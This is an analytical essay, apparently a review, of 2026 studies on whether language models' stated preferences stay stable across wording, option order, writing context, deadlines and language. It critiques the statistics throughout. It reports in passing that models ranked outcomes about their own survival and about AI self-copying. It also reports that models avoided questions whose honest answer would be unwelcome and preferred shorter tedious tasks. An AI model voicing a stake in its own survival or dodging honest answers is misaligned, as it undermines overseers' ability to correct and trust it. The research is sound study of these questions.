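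In one example from the study, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response offering support and financial advice. But when it had to choose between pairs of responses, it chose a different one in all eight comparisons that included it. The situation was the same throughout, so at least one of the two methods gives a misleading picture of what the model prefers.

Option order had a significant effect in all 18 configurations that qualified for that test. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight leaned away from it, so the median effect of 2.2 percentage points in favour of the first option understates the typical size of the effect. The largest lean was 15.7 points. Because every pair appeared in both orders, a lean of that size means the model picked the same position both times in at least 31% of pairs.

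Chetvergov and colleagues found one preference that persisted in all 17 qualifying models when the order of the answers was reversed. Each model had earlier written its own answer to the situation, and it favoured that answer over the prepared ones. On a scale where +1 means always choosing its own answer in both orders and −1 means never doing so, the median was 0.79. So models that are sensitive to order can still have strong preferences. The models might prefer the style of their own answers rather than what the answers recommend, but the experiment can't distinguish the two.

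Letting a model reply in free text changes more than reversing a scale does, because the model can reason in its reply and can also refuse both options. If it refuses whenever both options are bad, the free-text ratings will leave out comparisons that the forced-choice ratings include. The two sets of ratings could then disagree even if the model's preference within each pair stayed the same.

### Reordering a questionnaire

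In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models, which rated statements about themselves from 1 to 5. The researchers put the statements in 250 random orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each. They set the temperature to zero for these tests, so very little of the variation in the ratings should be random.

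Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with over 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had standard deviations above 0.3, which the paper calls significant instability. For comparison, a model that answers 4 in nine runs and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. That much variation would hardly matter for one question, but an average of 0.3 could also come from a model that gives the same answer every time on some questions and widely varying answers on others.

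Reordering the questions also changed the context for each one, because the models answered them one at a time in a single conversation. After a model calls itself outgoing, for example, its later answers may change to stay consistent with that. Paraphrasing the questions is a cleaner test of wording, and it significantly increased variability in the four models with more than 50 billion parameters.

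In tests at a temperature of 0.6, reasoning made the answers more variable in most cases. The models generally became more certain of the number they finally gave, but their justifications and conclusions varied between runs. Reasoning seems to make answers more consistent only when it leads to the same conclusion each time, which is less likely when rating "I see myself as talkative" than when adding numbers.

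### The value-ladder test

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) instead varied how much of something an option offers. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it picks B over the improved version but agrees that the improved version is better than A, its preferences form a cycle.

*Incoherent Values?* took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven tiers. The slides give one ladder in full. The original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes", is tier 4. Tier 1 is a faint flicker of contentment, and tier 7 is happiness more intense than the person has ever felt, with laughter or tears.

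A failure means little if the tiers are in the wrong order, so the researchers checked 146 ladders with another model, GPT-5.5. It compared every pair of tiers in both orders, ranked all seven at once, and looked for steps that changed something other than the intended property. They kept the 100 ladders that passed all three checks.

They then had each model choose between each tier and each of 30 fixed statements about other matters, asking 20 times per pair, ten in each order. For every ladder and fixed statement, a curve shows how often the model chose the ladder's outcome at each tier, from the worst (tier 1) to the best (tier 7). Each model's 3,000 curves require 420,000 questions. A curve passes if it never falls. The paper calls this standard strict monotonicity, though it allows a curve to stay level.

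When models compared two tiers of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared each tier with a fixed statement, only 59.5% of the curves showed no drop in the probability of choosing the tier as it improved. For example, when GLM-4.5-Hybrid compared levels of happiness with saving one alligator from death, it became less likely to choose happiness as the level rose from tier 3 to tier 4, and again from tier 6 to tier 7.

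The table shows the six models that the researchers tested with reasoning both off and on. The last column gives the number of ladders on which the model got every direct comparison right.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant upward trend | Ladders with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% | 24 → 64 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% | 56 → 79 |
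| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% | 70 → 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% | 74 → 72 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% | 47 → 20 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% | 63 → 49 |

Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fall by 17 to 33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 family. It helped Opus and Nemotron only slightly and made GLM worse. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale, because the smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning beats the largest without it. They also dispute Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with scale, since the mid-sized model beats the largest whether reasoning is on or off. The last column, however, shows that in direct comparisons the larger GPT-5.4 models completed more ladders without an error than the smaller ones did, with and without reasoning.

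The base version of GLM-4.5 scored lowest, at 10.1%. It had not had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers think this supports the idea that a base model contains many possible characters and that later training selects among them.

### How much instability the ladders show

The 97.3% and 59.5% figures measure different things. The first is the share of single comparisons that a model gets right, and the second is the share of whole curves with no dip at any of six steps. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a dip, about 60% of curves would have no dip.

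The direct comparisons look much less impressive under a similar standard. Across the 15 configurations that took both tests, models got every direct comparison right on only 54.5% of ladders. This standard is stricter in one way, since it requires all 42 answers to be correct. Still, it shows that a model can be right 97% of the time and often fail when a single mistake counts as failure. The 59.5% average also includes the base model, which did not take the direct test. Without it, the average is 62.8%.

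A curve fails strict monotonicity if it reverses direction at all, however slightly. The paper's example is a curve that climbs from 10% to 90% but slips from 50% to 48% on the way. To measure the overall shape, the researchers found the closest curve that only rises or only falls, and calculated how much of the variation between tiers it explains. This measure, called isotonic R², averages 0.932, where 1 is a perfect fit. For seven random numbers, the average would be about 0.27 if only rising curves were fitted. A test for an upward trend was also significant in 77.2% of curves, so the models clearly respond to the tiers.

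But the dips aren't all tiny. A curve that never falls has an R² of 1, so only the failing curves can lower the average. For the 15 configurations other than the base model, the failing curves must average roughly 0.8, or a little more if the researchers left out flat curves, whose R² is undefined. The curve that slips from 50% to 48% scores above 0.999, while a curve that goes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 scores 0.61 because it reverses completely at tier 6. The typical failure is therefore somewhere between a slight dip and a full reversal. A curve that falls steadily also has an R² of 1, although that would be a worse failure than either.

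The 20 trials per pair don't help much in judging the size of a dip, because the researchers set the temperature to zero. When the model answers without reasoning, a typical pair will therefore have a win rate of 0% or 100% if the model picks the same outcome in both orders, and 50% if it picks the same letter. A drop from 100% to 50% may mean only that the two outcomes were nearly equal and the model's answer changed in one of the two orders.

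Flat curves raise the opposite problem, because they make models look more coherent than they are. A model that always answered "A" would choose the ladder's outcome 50% of the time at every tier and would pass on all 3,000 curves. A model that always chose to save the alligator would also pass. That preference may be coherent, but it doesn't show how the model responds to more happiness. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Opus's curves never fell but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least a quarter of its passing curves showed no reliable increase.

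This makes the benefit of reasoning harder to interpret. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with an upward trend in all six models in the table, so some of the improvement in the GPT-5.4 family may come from curves that became flat. Flattening probably isn't the whole explanation, because all three GPT-5.4 models also had more error-free ladders when they reasoned, and flat curves don't affect that count.

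The base model's score is even harder to interpret, and it is weak evidence about how many characters the model contains. The researchers couldn't rely on the model to answer with a letter as instructed, so they used the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. If those probabilities went directly into the curves, exact ties would be rare and even a tiny dip would mean failure, while a chat model can pass with a level curve. Seven different numbers in random order rise all the way only once in 5,040 tries on average, so 10.1% would be far better than chance. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of these curves. According to an appendix, the base model's trend runs the wrong way, but 87.4% of its curves passed what the same appendix describes as a test for rising preference.

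#### When a better tier reads worse

The tiers also differ in wording. Tier 4 of the happiness ladder is a plain sentence of seven words, while the tiers around it are longer and more elaborate. Tier 3, for example, describes "a mild, low-key happiness" and explains how mild it is. GLM-4.5-Hybrid's two dips came at tiers 4 and 7. It chose tier 3 over the alligator more often than it did tier 4, perhaps because tier 3 has more detail. The dip at tier 7 may have occurred because tears and uncontrollable laughter sound unpleasant. One curve can't establish either explanation, but tier 4 is the only tier that Opus didn't write, so if dips clustered there across all the ladders, that would suggest that style is responsible.

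The audit doesn't remove this worry. GPT-5.5 checked the ladders for unintended changes and judged all six steps clean in only nine of the 146. Another 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers kept those unless they failed another check. So at least 91 of the final 100 ladders had at least one step that GPT-5.5 didn't clearly approve. Several wordings of each tier would help far more than 20 copies of one wording, for the reasons given in the discussion of variance.

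Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures can't be just noise because they cluster in certain subjects. Averaged across models with reasoning off, 68% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 40% about religion and 38% about personal freedom. However, the final set contains four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion, so a single badly written ladder could explain the result for religion.

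The pass rate still implies a dip at roughly one step in 13 for the 15 configurations other than the base model, and about one in 28 for Opus with reasoning, if dips are independent. Some of these dips will be near-ties or effects of style, but those are unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.4's. Without reasoning, it made no errors on 70 of the 100 ladders, yet only 41.3% of its curves against outside statements never fell. It can usually identify the better outcome, but its choices often don't reflect this when the alternative is something else.

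The ladders therefore suggest that models usually want more of a good thing but are unreliable about small improvements when they compare them with something unrelated. To show that a dip is a genuine cycle, we would need to find that, across several wordings, the model usually chooses the lower tier over the fixed statement and the fixed statement over the higher tier. The paper defines measures that would identify the larger reversals but doesn't report results for those measures.

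### Newer models and a simple gamble

Most of the models in these experiments are no longer the strongest available. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which were points in a game, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers repeated each choice 50 times and estimated the sure amount at which each model switched from the gamble. They then rewrote the prompt in 37 ways, added 31 different sentences, and changed the option order and the answer format.

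The switching points of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 hardly moved. Option order had no effect on them, and format shifted them by at most 0.19 tokens. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by 0.95 tokens with the option order and by 1.46 depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. These figures measure how much the answers varied, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text calls it the most stable.

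The results for rewriting leave out the most extreme fifth of the variants, so a few wordings may have had a larger effect. The sure amounts also rose in steps of one token, so a shift too small to cross a step could easily go unnoticed. Even so, the results varied far less than the earlier experiments would lead us to expect.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are stable here because they calculate. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, and a model that works this out will switch at the same point however the question is worded. Older OpenAI models came closer to the average value when the researchers let them explain their reasoning or showed them all the amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier. If they are right, the stability comes from the arithmetic and may not carry over to questions with nothing to calculate.

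To check this, the researchers reworded more realistic scenarios in which models tended to be cautious. When a scenario stated a definite consequence for the worse outcome, such as a bridge closing, rewording shifted the switching point by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale, even though the models weren't maximising the average. When the worse outcome was just a lower number, such as less revenue, the shift was 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers think models are stable when a scenario offers one obvious rule to follow, such as maximising the average or keeping the bridge open.

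In some of the unstable scenarios, though, most of the shift came from adding the sentence "your goal is to maximize X". That sentence gives the model a new instruction, so a model that takes more risks after reading it is probably doing what the user asked.

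## Experiments in which the circumstances change

Telling a model to maximise something changes its task as well as the wording of the question. Some researchers make changes like this on purpose, giving the model a different kind of text to write, a different deadline or a different person to answer. They then check whether its choices change more than they do after a rewording. If so, wording can't be the whole explanation. The model might have a conditional desire, or it might just be reproducing what people tend to say in that kind of text, and few experiments separate these two possibilities.

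### Five kinds of writing

The largest of these experiments is *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, which collected over 1.2 million choices from Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers placed each choice in one of five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a vlog script or a "neutral" context with only the question. Each prompt opened with a line such as "You are writing a reddit post", gave the two options, and then told the model to write the text and say which option it preferred. The model could write up to 768 tokens before naming its choice, and it wasn't allowed to refuse or declare a tie.

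In the first half of the study, the models compared 15 countries. Four questions were matters of opinion, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people, and two were factual, about which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. Every context included all 105 pairs of countries in both orders, 20 times each. The questions came from an earlier audit by Francisco Kerche, Matthew Zook and Mark Graham, who concluded that ChatGPT has a built-in bias towards the Global North, roughly the richer countries.

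For each question, the researchers used a statistical test to check whether each pair of contexts produced different winners. With six questions and ten pairs of contexts, that made 60 tests per model. For Llama-3.3-70B, they repeated the test after rewording the prompts and after changing the temperature.

| What changed | Significant tests | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 | 3 |
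| Wording | 3 of 30 | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 7.5 |

At the study's 5% threshold, the result for temperature is what chance alone would produce. The result for wording is slightly higher, but if the tests were independent, chance would produce three or more significant results about 19% of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain the result for context, where 22 of 60 tests were significant. The effect of context also appeared at four lower temperatures (25 to 31 of 60 tests) and with the reworded prompts (31 of 60).

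Wording could still have an effect that these counts miss, because the test detects a shift in one direction across all the pairs, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. A second test, corrected for the number of comparisons, checked whether each country's position in the ranking had changed. Context changed 35.6% of positions and rewording changed 8.9%, so wording does affect this model's ranking, but about a quarter as often as context does.

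The wording control, though, covers only one model and one alternative set of prompts, which differ from the originals by little more than a synonym. For example, "writing" a Reddit post became "composing" one. Reversing a rating scale or rewriting a scenario changes a prompt much more than this, so we can conclude only that context matters more than a light rewording.

Across all five models, 37% of the 300 context tests were significant, from 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figure for factual questions was 31%, but a test can be significant even when almost all the answers are stable. On life expectancy, six of Claude's ten tests were significant. Yet if we exclude answers that flipped with the order of the options, as the test does, Claude picked the same winner every time in 104 of the 105 pairs. The exception was Saudi Arabia against the United States,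 which have similar life expectancies. Pairs where the answer never varies don't affect the test, so all six significant results must come from that one pair.

### Why the researchers call the shifts structured

The researchers call the effects of context "structured, not stochastic", mainly because different models shift in the same direction. To measure this, they took the average rank of the eight countries in the Global South and subtracted the average rank of the seven in the Global North. The result is 7.5 if every northern country ranks above every southern one, and negative if the southern countries rank higher on average.

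Three of the five models, Claude, Qwen and Mistral, leaned towards the South on the opinion questions, so the models don't share a bias. But all five leaned further south than their own average when writing a vlog script, and further north in the neutral context, which was a bare question. An audit using only bare questions will therefore measure each model near the northern end of its range. Bare questions also influence style, since models answered them in formal prose and hedged more than in any other context.

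Five models would agree by luck about the direction of one context's effect only one time in 16. With five contexts to choose from, they would agree about two of them roughly one time in 20. That is decent evidence against pure chance, but the repeat of the experiment with reworded prompts is better. These are the two sets of gaps for Llama-3.3-70B on the opinion questions:

| | Neutral | News | Reddit | School | Vlog |
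|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 2.68 | 2.61 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 0.67 |
| Reworded | 2.41 | 2.75 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 1.00 |

This profile is stable by the standard of the summer-camp study, since the gaps are nearly the same both times. But most of the pattern comes from the vlog script. In the original data, two contexts differ by 0.88 on average, about six times the average effect of rewording. Without the vlog script, the average difference falls to 0.30, about three times the effect of rewording.

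A pattern that repeats and appears in many models could still be a systematic artefact, such as position bias. The shifts would count as conditional structure only if they followed some relevant feature of the context. The contexts differ in formality, audience and point of view, but formality doesn't predict the results in the table. Reddit posts and vlog scripts are both informal, yet the gap for Reddit posts matches the one for school essays.

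The shift towards the South in the vlog script might be due to point of view, since this is the only context that requires the model to write in the first person. If so, a first-person travel podcast should produce the same shift, and a vlog script with an impersonal narrator should not. The study didn't include new contexts to test predictions like this.

### Whose preference is in the post?

A model writing a Reddit post may express the view that such a post would take. One of Claude's most striking shifts looks like an example. Claude ranked a US housing crash in which prices fell by 30% much higher in Reddit posts than in other contexts. Many people on Reddit can't afford a house and would welcome a crash, so it seems more likely that Claude was writing in their voice than that it wants house prices to fall whenever it writes a Reddit post.

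The researchers distinguish their contexts from persona prompts, in which a model plays a character, because a writing task doesn't change who the model is supposed to be. But they say the model must write the vlog script in the voice of the user who will deliver it. When the model is then asked which country "you" prefer, its answer may describe the user's preference.

This would also explain why models from four companies shift in the same direction. They learned from similar text, so they probably have similar ideas of what vloggers say. The researchers suggest instead that each context brings out a different set of values absorbed from the training data. Both explanations predict the same choices here, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't distinguished a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.

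In one check, they had Llama-3.3-70B answer the country questions with only the name of its choice, and kept everything except the opening line the same in every context. The number of significant tests rose from 22 to 41, partly because fewer answers depended on the order of the options. The vlog script's effect on the North-South gap fell from 2.0 positions to 1.0. So the context can have an effect even when the model doesn't write the post or argue itself into a position first. The model could still be choosing whichever country would suit the post.

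It is hard to call these shifts conditional desires. If the choice determines what the post will argue, the context is relevant, but the preference is about what to put in a Reddit post. Knowing that preference is useful to a company that uses the model to write posts, but it is little evidence of whose life the model would save if it could. If the choice doesn't affect the post, it is hard to see why writing one should matter, and the shift looks more like an artefact. Mazeika and colleagues' check with the bug report was of this second kind, and it barely changed the models' scores.

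### Lives, money and exchange rates

The second half of *LLMs Contain Multitudes* used 50 outcomes adapted from *Utility Engineering*, covering human lives, money, animals, AI systems gaining power, the model's own survival, and world events such as nuclear war. The models compared each of the 1,225 pairs 20 times in each context, and the researchers fitted a separate Thurstone model to each context.

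The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. These results are compatible because, as with Mazeika and colleagues' rewording check, the correlation mostly reflects large differences, such as the one between curing Alzheimer's disease and nuclear war. Each outcome was also compared across ten pairs of contexts, and a significant change in any one of them was enough to include it in the 60.8%. Of the individual comparisons, 21.9% were significant.

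Many of the 50 outcomes are very close together. Fourteen describe either one death averted or one healthy year of life added in one of seven regions of the world. If a model valued lives almost equally, a tiny change in its scores could move a region several places in the ranking. A significant change in rank is therefore good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show that the change was large.

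Outcomes about animals and human lives changed rank most often, and those about world events least often. The evidence is weaker for self-preservation, which the researchers also count among the most unstable subjects. That group has only four outcomes, three of the five models ranked them in the same order in every context, and most of the instability comes from Mistral.

The result most clearly relevant to safety came from Claude. For six of the seven regions, it ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death when writing school essays. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other three contexts. An essay about AI may be a natural place to stress the dangers of AI, but a company that tested only one of these contexts would get a misleading picture of the others.

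#### How much of the 2.47 is real

The researchers also compared exchange rates between outcomes. For each pair, they divided one outcome's score by the other's in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest result by the smallest. This ratio was 2.47 for the median pair, averaged across the models. The amount of money equal in value to a human life, according to a model's scores, varied by a factor of 1.89.

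The ratio of the largest estimate to the smallest is above 1 even if context has no effect, because five estimates of the same quantity will never agree exactly. If each estimate were typically off by 10%, the largest would usually be about 1.25 times the smallest. If each were off by about 50%, the ratio would reach 2.47 even with no effect of context. The paper doesn't report what ratio five repeats of a single context would give, so we can't tell how much of the ratio is due to noise.

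Sampling error probably isn't that large, because each outcome took part in 980 comparisons in every context, which should fix most of the scores fairly well. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen without letting it reason, the median ratio was 1.36, compared with 2.33 when it reasoned. Noise can therefore account for a ratio of at most 1.36 without reasoning. Noise may well be higher when the model reasons, but it would have to be far higher to explain the whole difference. It seems safer to say that exchange rates do move between contexts, and that 2.47 overstates how much.

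The ratios have another weakness, which more data wouldn't fix. They depend on the zero of the scale, which the researchers set at the outcome "no change". Suppose a model scores a death averted at 4 and a million dollars at 2, a ratio of 2. If the model then comes to dislike "no change" by one more point, the scores become 5 and 3, and the ratio drops to 1.67, although the gap between them is the same. This is a realistic possibility, because Mistral strongly disfavoured "no change" in Reddit posts. Ratios also become erratic when a score is close to zero. For Mistral, the exchange rates of 5% of the pairs varied by a factor of more than 155.

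The wording and temperature controls covered only the questions about countries. For lives and money, we can turn to the finding in *Utility Engineering* that rewording left the fitted scores much the same. But that finding concerned the scores as a whole, and changing the context hardly affected those either (the correlation was 0.96). Nobody has yet shown that exchange rates are steadier under rewording than under a change of context.

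### A deadline that ought to change the answer

A deadline is a better test than a vlog script because we know which option it should favor, while it is hard to say how a vlog script should affect a choice between two countries. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered 30 models either $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts told the model to choose the greatest benefit within a set period, from one month to 50 years. If the period is between one and five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time.

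Each model received 960 prompts, which combined ten deadline conditions (one with no deadline), three sizes of the larger sum, both orders of the options, two label styles and eight framings of the situation. The table shows how often two of the models chose the larger, later sum, and how often they gave the same answer in both orders.

| Deadline | Opus 4.7: chose later sum | Opus 4.7: same in both orders | Qwen3-4B-Instruct: chose later sum | Qwen3-4B-Instruct: same in both orders |
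|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 92% | 96% | 92% |
| 1 year | 0% | 100% | 47% | 6% |
| 2 years | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 years | 0% | 100% | 53% | 6% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 97% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who knew the deadline could predict nearly all of Claude Opus 4.7's answers, although its overall rate of choosing the later sum, 39% of 960 prompts, makes it look undecided. This is the clearest kind of conditional structure, since the deadline is plainly relevant to the choice. Qwen3-4B-Instruct also looks undecided at one, two and five years, but this is because it picks whichever option comes first.

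Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' results to a crude rule, "under ten years, take the short-term option", rather than to reasoning about which payment would arrive in time. But the later payment always arrives after exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned carefully would switch at the same point. Their evidence for the crude rule is that the smaller Claude models become sensitive to the order of the options when the deadline is 20 or 50 years. Opus 4.7 doesn't, so the criticism seems unfair to it. Moving the later payment to three years would settle the question, because a model following the crude rule would then wrongly turn down the later payment when it had a five-year deadline.

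Position bias also depends on context. The order of the options had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B-Instruct's choices when there was no deadline, but almost completely determined them when the deadline was one to five years away. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. It made the right choice every time when the deadline was one to five years away, but without a deadline it chose the later sum 94% of the time when that option came second and 17% of the time when it came first.

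The results from the eight framings are harder to interpret. Some framings change the circumstances, such as whether the model is advising the head of a household or a committee. Others are instructions about how to answer, such as to work step by step or to emphasise long-term thinking. A model that chooses the later sum after being told to emphasise long-term thinking is probably just following the instruction. The framings moved some models by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others. Changing the labels from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y" made little difference to most models at deadlines of six months and ten years, but it made several model families less stable at deadlines in between.

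The researchers compared all these influences directly only for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. At deadlines between one and five years, order had by far the largest effect, framing had a moderate one, and the labels and reward size had almost none. That ranking may not hold for other models. Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in both orders at those deadlines, so order can't have been the main influence on it.

### Who is asking

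Companies also test whether a model's preferences depend on the person it is talking to. The welfare assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers the model's preferences between tasks and how it trades off improvements to its own welfare against the values it acquired in training. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, choices between pairs of options in a narrow welfare scenario shifted substantially depending on who asked and how.

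Changing who asks a question is different from changing how it is worded, because the asker can be a relevant part of the context. A model might have a reason to be more open about its treatment with someone who can change that treatment, much as an employee might be with a manager. It has no such reason to answer differently when the same person rewords the question. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to have each asker use each wording. The evidence also comes from a single family of models.

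### Values in real conversations

All of these experiments use situations that researchers made up. Anthropic has also studied what its models do in ordinary use. An earlier project analysed 700,000 anonymised conversations and identified more than 3,000 values in Claude's responses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* condensed these into 339 broader values and looked for them in 309,815 conversations where people had asked for something with no single right answer. The sample covered three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude's website, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.

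Claude itself labelled each value as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers then identified values that tend to appear together and summarised them in four scales, including one from warmth to rigour and another from deference to caution. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that a model wouldn't appear warm just because people had asked it for comfort.

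Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Its explanations were fuller in English and briefer in Arabic. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and form different impressions of how good it is. The company doesn't know what causes these differences or how many of them are desirable. Claude may have learned less consistent values in languages with less training data, or it may be following the conversational norms of each language.

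Language is hard to classify as context or wording. A translated question has the same content, and when Mazeika and colleagues translated their forced-choice questions, the models' scores hardly changed. But someone who writes in Arabic may expect a warmer reply than someone who writes in English, and an assistant trying to suit its reader would take this into account. The two studies don't conflict, since a model could rank outcomes the same way in every language and still deliver bad news more gently in some.

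The differences are modest for any single conversation. Opus 4.7 leans towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations, and Sonnet 4.6 leans towards deference by 0.14. If scores for both models are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 will be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 only about 61% of the time. The four scales combined account for just 15% of the variation between conversations in the values that Claude expresses.

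Observing real use has advantages over the experiments because the model isn't forced to choose between two options and the requests are ones that people actually make. It can also reveal differences that a researcher wouldn't have thought to test, such as Claude admitting errors more readily in Dutch.

But people weren't assigned to languages at random. Those who write to Claude in Hindi may differ from those who write in Russian in age, profession or what they use it for, and adjusting for broad categories of task and topic won't remove all of these differences. Controlling for the user's values may also hide the kind of conditional preference we are looking for, such as Claude being gentler with people who value kindness. We also can't rule out that Claude, as the labeller, recognises warmth more readily in some languages than in others.

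The more basic limit is that expressing a value is different from making a choice. A warm reply to a business plan doesn't show whether Claude would have picked a blunter one if offered both, and each conversation happens only once, so there is no second version to compare it with. Researchers could create that comparison by translating one business plan into Hindi and Russian and asking Claude in each language whether to invest in it. If the decision stays the same and only the tone differs, what varies is how Claude speaks to people. If the decision changes too, they would have to find out whether it depends on the language itself or on what Claude infers about the person asking.

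## Choices that the model has to carry out

In most of the experiments so far, a model only names an option, and the outcomes described, such as the model receiving a ceramic mug or an alligator dying, never happen. Some researchers instead make the model do the task it picks, or test whether the outcomes it says it prefers affect how well it works.

### Shorter versions of tedious tasks

*AI Revealed Preferences* provides the closest real case to an assistant that wants brevity in code reviews but not in essays. It offered 20 models two versions of the same task, one exactly twice as long as the other. Each model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line and then completed the version it had chosen.

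The three tedious tasks were converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, writing numbers as Roman numerals, and alphabetizing words. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, inventing joke meanings for acronyms, and writing one-sentence metaphors for abstract nouns such as regret. For most tasks, the choice ranged from 5 items against 10 up to 80 against 160. Metaphors take more words, so those lists ranged from 1 against 2 up to 16 against 32. For each task, each model made 30 choices at each of five sizes, for a total of 900 choices per model. The shorter list came first or second at random.

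A model might avoid long lists whatever the task, so the researchers compared tasks at equal output length. For each model and task they fitted

P(chose shorter) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × log₂T)))

where T is the average number of tokens the model needed for the shorter list. Each doubling of the length adds b to the log-odds of choosing the shorter version. The researchers then averaged the fitted probability over the middle 80% of the model's output lengths, and subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones.

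Suppose b is 1 for both kinds of task, while a is −7 for tedious tasks and −8 for creative ones. At 256 tokens, the model picks the shorter tedious list 73% of the time and the shorter creative list 50% of the time. Averaged between 64 and 1,024 tokens, these rates are 68% and 50%, a gap of 0.18.

The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this gap was larger in more capable models. The correlation between the gap and a general index of ability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that never do, which could be chance with so few models. The more capable reasoning models chose shorter tedious lists and longer creative ones, while in the other group only the choices about tedious lists changed much with ability.

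Position bias could explain some of this rise. It pulls both averages towards 50%, so a less biased model can show a larger gap without having a stronger preference. But in the paper's experiment on choosing questions, position bias didn't clearly fall with ability among the nine reasoning models, so I doubt it explains much of the 0.83.

The researchers call these revealed preferences because the model has to do the work it chooses. This is a good reason to trust a person's choice, since the longer list would take them an afternoon. It is less clear how much effort 80 extra temperatures take a model, and the researchers treat output tokens only as the best available stand-in for effort. Still, the options are real tasks in the conversation, so the result doesn't depend on the model imagining an outcome that will never happen.

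### Whether tedium is the condition

The researchers call three of the six tasks "tedious", but other words fit those three just as well. In an appendix, the researchers also describe them as mechanical and their outputs as objectively verifiable. The three tasks are also repetitive and leave no room for invention.

Temperature conversions also give the model a chance to be wrong, and the prompt told models not to show their working. If a model gets 1% of conversions wrong, a list of 80 has a 55% chance of containing a mistake and a list of 160 has an 80% chance. Metaphors can't be wrong in the same way, so a model that cared only about avoiding mistakes would prefer the shorter list of temperatures but have no such reason to prefer the shorter list of metaphors. One point against this explanation is that more capable models make fewer mistakes, so we might expect their gap to be smaller.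 But they may also be better at foreseeing their mistakes.

Tasks of equal length can also differ in their number of items. If a temperature takes 4 tokens and a metaphor takes 30, then 480 tokens is 120 temperatures but only 16 metaphors. The prompt states these numbers, so a model that avoids large numbers of items would look averse to tedium. The researchers could check this with their existing data by comparing tasks with equal numbers of items.

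A condition has to apply to new cases, and six tasks are too few to show which condition does. For each of three new tasks, the table shows whether each explanation predicts that the model will favour the shorter version more than it does for the original creative tasks.

| New task | The model dislikes repetition | The model avoids mistakes | The model likes to invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying out a list of names | yes | no | yes |
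| Writing many metaphors for one word | yes | no | no |
| Solving puzzles that are all different | no | yes | yes |

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, though testing them would require several examples of each kind of task, in more than one wording. Another approach is to keep the temperatures and tell the model that a program will correct any errors. If the preference for the shorter list disappears, the model was probably avoiding mistakes. Even then, the length of its lists won't show which of the five structures described earlier produces the pattern.

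The same paper handles this problem better in its experiment on questions, where models chose which of two questions to answer and then answered it. The researchers labelled 514 questions on 15 features and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Based on the fitted scores, models would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar one without an unwelcome answer. The actual condition for avoiding a question could still be something else that tends to accompany unwelcome answers, but with hundreds of questions the researchers can separate the effect of unwelcome answers from those of obscenity, poor grammar or the risk of harm.

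### Advice and performance

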